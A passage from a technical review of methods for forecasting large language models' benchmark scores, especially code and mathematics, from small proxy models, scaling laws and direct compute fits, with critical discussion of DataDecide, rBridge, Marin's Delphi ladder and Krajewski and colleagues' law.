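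In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text datasets with three random seeds, using about 820,000 H100 GPU hours. The 1-billion-parameter models, trained on 100 billion tokens, served as the targets. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs for which the smaller models correctly predicted the better target, and guessing would give 50%.

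When the datasets were ranked by the average score of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests, the ranking correctly identified the better of two datasets for the target models about 80% of the time. The small models used about 2% as much compute as the targets. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, including the two-step method, but none was more accurate for the same compute. This is somewhat surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

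The standard two-step version missed the targets' scores by an average of 3.1 percentage points, even though the targets used only about 2.3 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit. An error of that size has little effect on a ranking of datasets if the forecasts are all too high, or all too low, by a similar amount.

For code, the choice of proxy made a large difference. Ranking datasets by the small models' scores on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, was little better than guessing, because these models solved almost none of them. When the researchers instead used the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, decision accuracy rose to about 80%. They report this accuracy with 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly enough to train one 10-million-parameter model. The ranking being predicted was still based on the target models' actual success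 at writing programs.

Some of these decisions may have been easy. The 25 datasets include one with its code removed and collections of ordinary web text. Almost any measure of familiarity with Python would separate those from a dataset rich in code. A developer choosing between two similar code-rich datasets might choose correctly less than 80% of the time.

On GSM8K and a second mathematics test, decision accuracy stayed close to guessing with either proxy. It rose above 80% only when the researchers also ranked the target models by the probability of the correct solution instead of by their scores. One likely reason is that the targets were too weak. If a 1-billion-parameter model solves very few of the problems, the order of the 25 targets depends largely on luck, and no measurement of smaller models can predict it. Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether changing the target is justified.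 A developer who does so has to assume that if training on a dataset makes correct solutions more probable, it will eventually lead to more correct answers.

### Using a stronger model's reasoning as the reference

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, found that small models give a noisy signal when the reference text is unlike the text they were trained on. An earlier method used references with phrases such as "Final Answer:" and "I hope it is correct", which rarely occur in ordinary text. A small model's loss on such phrases depends on whether its training data included that format, which has little to do with mathematics.

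Koh and colleagues' method, rBridge, replaces each benchmark's reference answer with a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a much stronger model writes for the same problem. On five benchmarks, small models' average loss was 75% lower on these traces than on the benchmarks' own answers. The method weights each token by the stronger model's confidence in it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is meant to give necessary calculation steps a high weight and arbitrary formatting choices a low one. Writing the traces costs less than $10 per benchmark. Koh and colleagues kept traces that reached a wrong answer, because early tests suggested that removing them would help very little.

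The main test used a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. It compared the two at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens. A curve was fitted to four fifths of these points and used to predict the rest, and this was repeated until every point had been predicted. The table gives the average errors in percentage points for different measurements of the small model.

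| Measurement of the 1B model | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own score on the test | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Loss on the benchmark's answer | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Loss on the reasoning trace | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Weighted loss on the trace (rBridge) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The small model's own score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, was so noisy that it trended in the wrong direction during training. The reasoning trace helped a great deal on GSM8K but hardly at all on HumanEval, perhaps because its reference programs already resemble the code in the training data. The weighting helped very little on any of the three tests.

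These errors are smaller than a developer should expect from a real forecast. The data used to fit the curve included scores from the 13-billion-parameter model at other points in its training, which a developer would not have before training it. Both models also improve as they see more text, so any measurement that changes steadily during training will track the larger model's score to some extent. Koh and colleagues compared rBridge with six other measurements, but not with the number of training tokens, which would have been a natural baseline.

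In a second test, which was closer to practical use, Koh and colleagues fitted a curve relating a 1-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset. They then trained a new small model on a different dataset and used the curve to predict how a 7-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset would score.

| Test | 7B score, old dataset | Predicted score, new dataset | Actual score, new dataset |
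|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.2% | 8.3% |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.9% | 52.3% | 51.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) | 10.2% | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 54.3% | 44.6% |

The predictions missed by an average of 2.5 points, about half the 5.0-point error from assuming that the new dataset would give the same scores as the old one. The method also picked the better dataset on all five tests. The GSM8K prediction was off by only 0.04 points, but that closeness is luck, because chance alone moves a score of 8% on that test by almost a point. The evaluation involved only one new dataset and did not include HumanEval.

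Koh and colleagues also used rBridge to rank the 25 DataDecide datasets. With models of fewer than 100 million parameters, it reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, using at least 100 times less compute than the other proxies needed for the same accuracy. The researchers tested this only on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA because they considered harder tests such as MATH500 too noisy at that scale.

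### Eighty ways to score a solution

Patel and colleagues also have the model read an expert's solution, but they measure more than the probability of each token. For example, they check whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices, where it ranks overall, and how uncertain the model is at that point. They combine ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving more weight to rare words or to places where the model is unsure. This gives 80 proxy metrics, all from a single reading of the last 1,000 tokens of the solution. The method needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a human. rBridge also needs the expert model's probabilities, which companies often don't release.

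The team first tried these metrics on the 18 reasoning models and six hard tests for which loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36. They learned a weighted combination of the 80 metrics from four of the tests and some of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two tests. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81. The best single metric, chosen the same way, reached only 0.54. On USACO, a set of programming olympiad problems, the combination reached 0.78, compared with 0.39 for rBridge and 0.25 for loss on web text. On AIME it reached 0.73, compared with 0.22 for rBridge and 0.37 for loss on web text.

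rBridge averaged 0.33 over the six tests, slightly worse than loss on web text. It had worked well when Koh and colleagues compared models built by the same recipe. This suggests that a proxy tested within one family may not be reliable for comparing different families.

On the DataDecide datasets, one of the 80 metrics reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Ranking by the small models' test scores needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy. But Patel and colleagues chose this metric after comparing all 80 against the true ranking. A developer has to choose one beforehand, and no single metric was best in every setting. The true ranking was also based only on multiple-choice tests.

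Patel and colleagues forecast scores in only one experiment, using checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a newer model in the OLMo family. For each of ten multiple-choice tests, they fitted a curve relating a proxy metric to accuracy during the first 80,000 training steps, then applied it to the final model at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on web-text loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. Errors varied widely, from 0.1 points on MMLU and 0.3 on HellaSwag to 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the curve based on compute was almost exactly right.

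This experiment followed one model as it trained for longer, so it does not show whether the method works from small models to large ones. For mathematics and code, the team extrapolated the proxy metrics but did not convert the results into scores. The errors were about 3% of each metric's range when forecasting to four times as much training.

### Delphi

Delphi comes closer to a real forecast of code and mathematics scores. It is from Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024 to develop language models in public and is now part of the nonprofit Open Athena.

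The ladder covers compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. At each of the smaller budgets, the team trained models of several sizes to find the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Some of these models were deliberately far from the best split. For example, one model released by marin-community has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter, compared with about 25 for the largest Delphi model. The team held out the models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP to test the forecasts.

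An accurate loss forecast also requires every model to be about equally well tuned. If the large model is tuned worse than the small ones, its loss will be higher than forecast. The Delphi recipe therefore sets the learning rate by a formula that includes the factor (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 628 billion tokens, this factor is about 0.19. The registered loss forecast came within 0.2% of the result across a 300-fold compute gap, which is strong evidence that the recipe works consistently at different sizes.

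To predict benchmark scores, Marin used bits per byte as the proxy for HumanEval and GSM8K, and the log probability of the answer options for MMLU. The Delphi models in the fit were too small to show where the S-shaped curve relating proxy to score rises, so the team fitted the curve to other models. The team's evaluation suite includes Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and Marin's own earlier 8-billion-parameter model.

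Outside models supply the missing data, but using them assumes that a given number of bits per byte corresponds to the same score whoever trained the model. Gadre and colleagues found that their relationship between loss and test results held only among models trained on the same data. A model trained on many worked mathematics problems written in a different style from GSM8K's solutions might solve more problems than its bits per byte suggest. A model that had seen the test solutions during training could have a very low loss on them and a high score, which would also distort the curve. Outside models such as Llama 3 8B also trained on far more tokens per parameter than Delphi. rBridge's failure across model families is another reason for caution, although the models in that comparison had more varied post-training.

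Marin describes only the loss forecast as registered in advance. According to the model card, the HumanEval, GSM8K and MMLU forecasts came from the same process. The card gives no predicted or actual scores for them and refers readers to the team's post *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* for the projections. The 0.2% error therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts.

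Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9% is also near the steepest part of the S-curve. Even a good forecast of bits per byte could therefore give a poor forecast of the score.

### Marin's later registered forecasts

Marin has since registered loss forecasts for larger models with a different design, mixture-of-experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The first has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time, and took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a loss of 2.252 before training and that the model finished with a lower one. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the difference at less than 1%, so the final loss was at least about 2.23. This difference is a forecasting error even though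 the model did better than forecast, and in relative terms it could be up to five times the error for Delphi.

The second model is much larger, with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) and 18 trillion training tokens. The full run was expected to take about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report. The ladder had four models of 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters and took about 1% as much compute as the full run. The small runs also revealed abnormalities in the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each parameter, and the team changed the recipe to prevent the large run from failing.

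Small runs also helped to choose the training data. In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) describes how the team sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, and trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups. They then used the results to fit a formula that estimates benchmark performance from the mixture. The team needed to know which mixture was best and could tolerate errors in the estimated scores, which is the kind of decision that DataDecide studied.

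The registered forecast is another forecast of loss, although Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes it as a prediction of the model's score on "a standard benchmark". That benchmark, Paloma, measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller than the full one. Open Athena called it a lower bound on performance because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. A lower bound is easier to satisfy than an exact forecast, since only performance below the bound would contradict it.

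In early September, Hall wrote that the run was so far "lining up with our predictions". *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026. By then the team had changed the data mixture and started training on longer stretches of text. These changes make the original forecast harder to judge, because a better result than predicted could come from better data late in training rather than an error in the curve.

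Dial also explains that the team wanted to show it could train large models predictably, and needed a strong reason to depart from designs that had proved stable. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs, the 129-billion-parameter model and one with 67 billion parameters, had finished within 1% of their loss targets. A developer trying a less familiar design should expect larger errors. Hall writes that smooth scaling laws let the team know "almost exactly what model we'll be getting" before a run begins. Marin's record supports this for loss, but the forecasts Marin registered for Delphi and the two later models did not include HumanEval or GSM8K scores.

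## Predicting accuracy directly from training compute

A direct forecast fits a curve to small models' benchmark scores against their training compute and extends it to the large model, without using a proxy metric. The fullest case for this approach is the Apple study by Krajewski and colleagues, who ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17.6 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They argue that a curve with only two constants describes the scores well, and the evidence for this is good over short extrapolations. They also argue that the curve forecasts better than the two-step method, but the evidence for this comes only from multiple-choice tests.

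### The formula

The main experiments used 20 training tokens per parameter and one data mixture: 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning. For each benchmark, Krajewski and colleagues fitted

−log(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants. The form resembles OpenAI's law for GPT-4, but Q is the ordinary score, so the forecast needs no conversion.

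Taking logarithms again gives log(−log Q) = log A − α log C, so log(−log Q) plotted against log C is a straight line. Scores on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag rise faster and faster at first and level off later. A power law for Q itself would be simpler, but it would miss the early acceleration because it flattens from the start.

The formula starts from a score of zero, so multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing:

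Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

To measure the chance level Q_random, the team trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10^17 FLOP, and averaged their scores. On ARC-Challenge this gave 21.5%, a little below the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for chance, a score of 61% becomes (0.61 − 0.215) / 0.785, or about 50%. HumanEval and GSM8K need no correction.

The paper's table of constants appears to have mislabeled columns. If we relabel them to match the reported scores, α is about 0.18 for HumanEval, 0.37 for GSM8K and 0.14 for LBPP, a harder set of programming problems. Ten times more compute therefore divides −log(Q) by 1.5, 2.4 and 1.4 respectively.

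### Different model shapes and repeated sampling

Developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. For these cases Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with parameters (N) and tokens (D):

−log(Q) = A/N^α + B/D^β

With the published constants for HumanEval, the formula predicts a score of about 30% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens. It predicts about 26% for a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on 392 billion tokens, even though training it takes the same compute. To test the formula, the team held out every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOP and every run at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. Its predictions for these runs were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points, or 6.4% of the score.

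Another version covers pass@k on programming tests:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ · log C · log k

The sign of α here is the opposite of its sign in the original law. With one sample, log k is zero and the formula reduces to log A + α log C, so α must be negative for scores to rise with compute. The original law has log A − α log C. The benefit of extra samples depends on β + δ log C, which is also negative and becomes more negative as compute increases. If this sum were −0.5 for some model, taking four samples instead of one would halve −log(Q), raising a score of 20% to 45%.

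The team fitted this version to HumanEval results with at most 32 samples and less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Its predictions for the remaining results were off by 2.8 points on average. An appendix derives the formula from bounds on pass@k, but the derivation relies on treating every problem as equally hard and simplifying several terms, so the formula is best treated as a description of the data.

### Why the choice of curve matters

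Suppose two models trained with 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP score 20% and 35% on a programming test. The table extrapolates from these scores using the direct law and a logistic curve, an S-curve that rises from 0% to 100% as the logarithm of compute grows. The compute gap is relative to the 10^22 FLOP model.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Compute gap | Direct law | Logistic curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
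| 10^21 | (fitted) | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 10^22 | (fitted) | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 6.7 × 10^22 | 6.7 | 48% | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 10^23 | 10 | 50% | 54% | 3.3 points |
| 10^24 | 100 | 64% | 71% | 7.4 points |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 75% | 84% | 9.6 points |

The curves separate because they start to flatten at different scores. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the direct law is steepest at a score of 37% and then flattens, while the logistic curve keeps getting steeper until 50%.

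A third, smaller model would not help much in choosing between the direct law and the logistic curve. At 10^20 FLOP, the direct law predicts 8.5% and the logistic curve 10.4%. Chance alone can move a score that low by about 2 points on a test the size of HumanEval with one sample per problem.

Krajewski and colleagues compared their law with a more flexible alternative, the broken neural scaling law, which joins two power laws with a smooth bend and has six constants. Each law gave the better forecast on six of the twelve benchmarks. The average relative errors, 4.7% for the simple law and 5.0% for the flexible one, were too close to settle which shape is right.

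They also tried adding a ceiling below 100%, to allow for faulty or ambiguous questions:

−log(Q) = A/C^α + E

The highest possible score is then e^(−E). The fit gave believable ceilings of 90% on PIQA, 91% on HellaSwag and 95% on LAMBADA. On WebQS, a set of factual questions on which the large models scored only about 23%, it gave a ceiling of 51%, which the team considers unlikely to be correct. Yet this version cut the forecast error on WebQS from 7.3% to 1.3%, which suggests that a curve can forecast well a short way ahead even if its ceiling is wrong.

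### Results on code and mathematics

For the main backtest, the team fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to forecast the scores of larger ones. The table gives the average errors for the three code and mathematics tests, first in percentage points and then relative to the true score.

| Test | Direct law | Broken neural scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.7 points (5.1%) | 2.9 points (8.3%) |
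| GSM8K | 5.6 points (9.7%) | 8.1 points (13.9%) |
| LBPP | 1.5 points (13.4%) | 0.7 points (6.7%) |
| Average of all twelve benchmarks | 2.0 points (4.7%) | 2.5 points (5.0%) |

LBPP has the smallest error of the three in points but the largest relative to its score, because the models solved only about 11% of its problems. An error of 1.5 points is more than an eighth of that score, while a similar error on HumanEval, where the held-out models scored around 33%, is about a twentieth.

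Forecast errors, measured in percentage points, were larger on GSM8K because its scores were climbing fastest. According to the fitted law, they rise from about 38% near the cutoff to 62% for the largest models, while HumanEval scores rise from 30% to 42%. An error of 5.6 points is fair for a rise that steep, but a developer choosing between two training recipes might need a more accurate forecast.

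Some of the error comes from the fitting procedure. The team used a different optimization method to fit the version with a ceiling, and the fitted ceiling was 100% for all three tests, which reduces the curve to the original law. Even so, the relative error fell from 13.4% to 6.2% on LBPP and from 5.1% to 3.8% on HumanEval, while it rose from 9.7% to 11.0% on GSM8K. For LBPP, changing the fitting method helped as much as switching to the six-constant curve.

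The compute gap in this backtest was at most 6.7, and it was below 2 for four of the ten held-out runs with 20 tokens per parameter. The two curves in the invented example above differ by only 2.5 points at a gap of 6.7, so good results at that gap don't show which curve to trust at a gap of 100 or 1,000.

In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues test lower cutoffs, down to 6 × 10^19 FLOP. At the lowest cutoff, the largest models used more than 600 times the cutoff's compute. They report that the direct curves remained fairly stable on most benchmarks, but they show these results only as plots. Lowering the cutoff also adds many models just above it to the test set, and these are easy to predict, which keeps the average error down.

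### Are direct forecasts better than two-step ones?

In the study's best-known comparison, the direct law's average relative error was 2.0%. A two-step forecast had an error of 6.4% when it used an S-curve to convert loss into accuracy, and 6.7% when it used a straight line. The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the direct law's average over all twelve is 4.7%.

The lower figure equals the average for five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA, HellaSwag and SciQ, a set of science questions). The standard deviation and the average for the broken neural scaling law also match those five tests, so the comparison appears to include no code or mathematics. On HumanEval, GSM8K and LBPP, the direct law's relative errors average 9.4%, but the published averages include no two-step result for comparison. Krajewski and colleagues say it is not obvious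 which proxy to use for code pass rates.

They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to compounding, in which small errors in loss grow into large errors in accuracy, as van Adrichem and colleagues saw on the Delphi ladder. But part of the difference may come from a poorer fit to the small models, where the S-curve version had a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the direct law.

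Bhagia and colleagues got the opposite result. Their direct forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average, and their two-step forecasts by about 4. But their ladder was much smaller, and their compute gaps were about 80-fold and 200-fold. Direct forecasting may work well only when the ladder reaches close to the target, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same code and mathematics tests over a long gap.

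### The case for keeping a proxy

The best reason to keep a proxy is that small models often have no usable scores. Krajewski and colleagues excluded any model scoring less than 5 points above chance, because scores that low were too noisy and distorted the fit. For LBPP they lowered the threshold to 2 points to have enough data. Under their fitted law, a model needs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP to reach 5% on HumanEval and about 3 × 10^20 to reach 5% on GSM8K, so most of the small models contributed nothing to the GSM8K forecast.

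A tenth of their training data was mathematical reasoning, which probably made this easier. On GSM8K, the 5-point rule would have excluded every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP, even though bits per byte still improved from one model to the next. A developer in that position has to use a proxy, sample far more answers or give the models hints.

A well-chosen proxy can also forecast better than compute. In an experiment with OLMo 3 7B, Patel and colleagues fitted curves to early HellaSwag scores using web-text loss, compute and a task-specific proxy. All three fitted well, but the loss curve overshot the final score by about 9 points, while the task-specific proxy's curve was almost exactly right. Proxies that fit early scores well can therefore give very different forecasts, at least within one model's training run. This is a reason to doubt Krajewski and colleagues' conclusion that a developer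 could choose whichever proxy was most convenient, which they drew after finding that nearly all the proxies they tried tracked accuracy closely.

A forecast with additional steps can also be accurate. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a forecast with three steps: from compute to the loss on each task's answers, from that loss to accuracy, and from the accuracies on 17 tasks to CORE, a combined score over a larger set of tasks. For a held-out model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the predicted CORE score was 0.384 and the actual score was 0.387. As with Gadre and colleagues' averages, errors on individual tasks can cancel in a combined score.

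In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu et al. (2026) group problems by difficulty, forecast the score on a subset that scales predictably, and convert that forecast into a score on the whole benchmark. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the average error over eight benchmarks was 1.55%.

Averaging scores across benchmarks also helps direct forecasts. When Krajewski and colleagues applied their law to the mean score on ten benchmarks, including HumanEval but not GSM8K or LBPP, the prediction was off by 1.2 points, a relative error of 2.1%.

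### Conditions for using the law

The constants hold only for one data mixture. The team also trained models on C4 web text alone, with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and these models' scores on code and mathematics never rose above chance. On eight other benchmarks, the same formula fitted the C4 models' scores well, but with different constants.

All the results are for base models of one standard design. Krajewski and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models or other optimizers, and they warn that instruction tuning and other post-training can change the scores in ways the law doesn't capture. They also report average errors without prediction intervals, so a developer who forecasts 50% on GSM8K can't tell from the study whether a score of 40% would be a normal forecast error or a sign of a problem in training.

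### Using scores from unfinished training runs

Krajewski and colleagues used the score at the end of each training run. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, a study from Meta, extend direct fits to the scores along the way. For a multiple-choice test, they first convert accuracy into a logit:

logit accuracy = ln[(accuracy − a) / (1 − accuracy)]

Here *a* is the lowest score the curve allows, usually chance level. The study then fits a power law relating final logit accuracy to compute. On HellaSwag the result is very similar to a logistic curve, the rival shape from the example above, and it also fits this study's data closely.

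To cover the rest of training, they assume that models of every size follow the same path once the scores are suitably rescaled:

M(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) · M_offset + Φ(x) · M_final

M is the logit accuracy, x is the fraction of training completed, Φ is the shared path and M_offset is a fitted constant. Suppose M_offset is 3 and Φ is 1.1 halfway through training. A model that should finish with a logit of 0 would then be at −0.3 at the halfway point. On a test with a floor of 25%, its accuracy would be 57% halfway through and 62.5% at the end. A developer could compare the large model with this path during the run, and could use unfinished checkpoints of the small models to estimate the curve.

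Models follow the shared path only if they are trained with the same number of tokens per parameter and the same learning-rate schedule. They also need to be large enough, which means at least about 2 billion parameters when trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Bu and colleagues show that the curves fit the benchmark scores of models they had already trained, but for held-out models they forecast only loss. The benchmarks are multiple-choice and question-answering tests such as HellaSwag, ARC and PIQA, with no programming or mathematics. The longest forecast was for MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, across an about 130-fold gap in compute. It came within 0.3% of the final loss, but the fit included three early checkpoints from MAI-Base-2's own training, so a developer could not have made this forecast before the run began.

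## Which benchmarks resist prediction, and why

Most of the accurate forecasts described so far are for benchmarks that the researchers selected, sometimes after leaving out the noisy ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) instead examined the scores of Gadre and colleagues' 104 models on all 46 tasks, including the 29 that Gadre and colleagues had left out of their main average. The scores were close to a linear function of the transformed loss on 18 tasks (39%), but not on the other 28.

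Lourie and colleagues sort those 28 tasks into five groups. On tasks with inverse scaling, scores fall as loss improves. On nonmonotonic tasks, scores change direction, as GPT-4's result did on Hindsight Neglect. On noisy tasks, scores improve overall but scatter widely, and on trendless tasks they show no pattern. On breakthrough tasks, scores stay flat and then climb, so an S-curve fits them better than a straight line.

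The 39% is the share of tasks on which a line described all of Lourie and colleagues' models together well. They did not hold out the large models and try to predict their scores, so the figure is not a success rate for forecasts, although Patel and colleagues cite it as showing that only a minority of such scaling laws extrapolate reliably. Lourie and colleagues also count every S-shaped curve as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Both Meta and Bhagia's team routinely fitted S-curves, with good results on some tests, so their method might have predicted scores on some of the breakthrough tasks.

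### Small models near chance level

Most of these models may have been too weak at the harder tasks for their scores to show a trend, and the data largely support this explanation. Of the 104 models, 95 had at most 0.411 billion parameters, and by the 6ND formula each of those 95 used at most about 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP of training compute. Benchmark scores in the Delphi ladder were still near chance at that scale. Gadre and colleagues had left out their 29 tasks for the same reason.

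But weak models don't fully explain why some benchmarks resist prediction. CommonsenseQA passed Gadre and colleagues' filter, yet its scores still rose and fell. MMLU scores were close to chance for these models but still trended upward.

Later work with stronger models finds fewer unpredictable tasks. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (the 2026 study that forecast CORE scores) kept 17 of its 22 tasks. To be kept, a task had to meet two conditions: the model trained on the most tokens beat chance by at least 2 points, and accuracy tended to rise with training (a Kendall's τ of at least 0.5). This test is much easier to pass than one that requires a close fit to a line, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

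A task's scores may be predictable from larger models but not from the small ones a developer uses to make the forecast. If scores start to rise only above 10^21 FLOP, a ladder of models that stops at 10^20 FLOP can't be used to predict them. Krajewski and colleagues likewise found that direct forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task.

### The same task in two studies

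Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, the collection of models that Magnusson and colleagues trained on 25 datasets. Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4 web text, so that they could plot both sets of models on the same axes. Three tasks stood out:

- CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models, which had only 20 million to 1 billion parameters.
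- BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed no trend in DataDecide and a visible one in the older models. Lourie and colleagues put this down to the DataDecide models covering too narrow a range of losses.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but with different shapes and amounts of noise.

The two projects used different architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples, and the older one gave fewer answer options on CommonsenseQA. Any of these differences could have changed the curve. Mistakes can also change it. The testing software behind at least some of the older results marked the wrong answers as correct on Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that task out of their analysis.

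The text used to measure loss also matters. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama follow the same curve when loss is measured on C4 text. When it is measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models look much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models look better when loss is measured on C4 text, but the C4 models look better when it is measured on code.

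Both plots show the same models and scores, though. Gadre and colleagues had already found that models trained on C4 behave unpredictably on code. A C4 model that reaches a given loss on code is probably a stronger model overall than a RedPajama model with the same loss, so it scores higher on an English test. The reversal is a good reason not to rank datasets by their models' scores at equal loss. Comparing the models at equal training compute avoids the problem.

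### All-or-nothing grading

Some of the irregular curves come from how a test awards points. One wrong token can make a whole answer wrong, just as one wrong step does in a GSM8K solution. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right independently with the same probability, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. In the table, the error rate per token halves from each row to the next.

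| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.975 | 9.75 | 78% |

A model in the top row would score zero on a 100-question test more than half the time, even though it gets most tokens right. If its token error rate halved twice, it would solve a third of the questions.

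Wei, Tay and colleagues documented jumps of this kind in 2022 and called the abilities emergent. As *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* explains, such abilities are hard to predict because the smaller models all seem to perform equally badly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps are a product of the metric. In Gadre and colleagues' summary of the argument, the chance of writing an answer of ℓ tokens exactly is about

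PP^(−ℓ)

where PP is the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a probability of 0.8 per token, and 1.25^(−10) gives the 11% in the table. A grader who gave credit for each correct token would see steady progress instead of a jump.

Later evidence supports this explanation for many tasks. Hu and colleagues found measurable pass rates in models that an ordinary test would have scored at zero, so some jumps come from drawing too few samples. But smoother metrics have not removed every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Du, Zeng and colleagues, which argued that some abilities can be predicted only after pretraining loss falls below a threshold. Krajewski and colleagues say these thresholds may be true breaks in the curve. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao, Qin and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent" whatever the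 metric. All-or-nothing grading also cannot fully explain the accelerated emergence that Hu and colleagues saw.

The 2023 argument therefore explains many jumps, but not all of them. It is also of limited help to forecasters, because one wrong token usually makes a program fail, and developers still need to know how often the whole program is right. When answers are long, a small error in the per-token forecast becomes a large error in the forecast for the whole answer. If token errors were independent, a 100-token answer would have a 37% chance of being correct at 99% per-token accuracy, but only 13% at 98%. Real token errors are not independent, which makes the conversion harder still.

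### The probability of wrong options

On multiple-choice tests, a larger model can give the right answer more probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong option, because that option has an even higher probability, as in the question about luster. A correct choice is guaranteed only when the right answer has more than half of the total probability.

The ARC-Challenge results described earlier were typical of the five model families and twelve benchmarks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. They expected compute to correlate most strongly with the log probability of the right answer and least strongly with accuracy, with the other metrics in between. This full order held in 82% to 90% of the combinations they checked, depending on the type of correlation.

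Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a smoother metric, restored very little of the lost relationship with compute. The Brier score adds up, over all options, the squared difference between the model's probability and the ideal one (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so a model that is nearly right gets a better score than one that is far off. Removing all-or-nothing grading wasn't enough, because the Brier score still depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

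Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these shifts do not cancel out over a large test. Suppose two models give the right answer a probability of 0.4 on every four-option question, leaving 0.6 for the three wrong options. A model that always spreads the 0.6 evenly scores 100%, while one that always puts it on a single wrong option scores zero. Both models have the same average probabilities, so a forecaster also needs to know how each model divides its probability within each question.

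In practice, the division of probability between correct and wrong options often changes fairly regularly within one ladder of models. Bhagia and colleagues forecast HellaSwag to within about 2 points using only the loss on correct answers, which would have been impossible if the probabilities of the wrong options had varied erratically. Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations for individual questions, not the error in a forecast of the average score. The mechanism they propose is convincing, but the size of its effect on forecasts probably varies a great deal between benchmarks.

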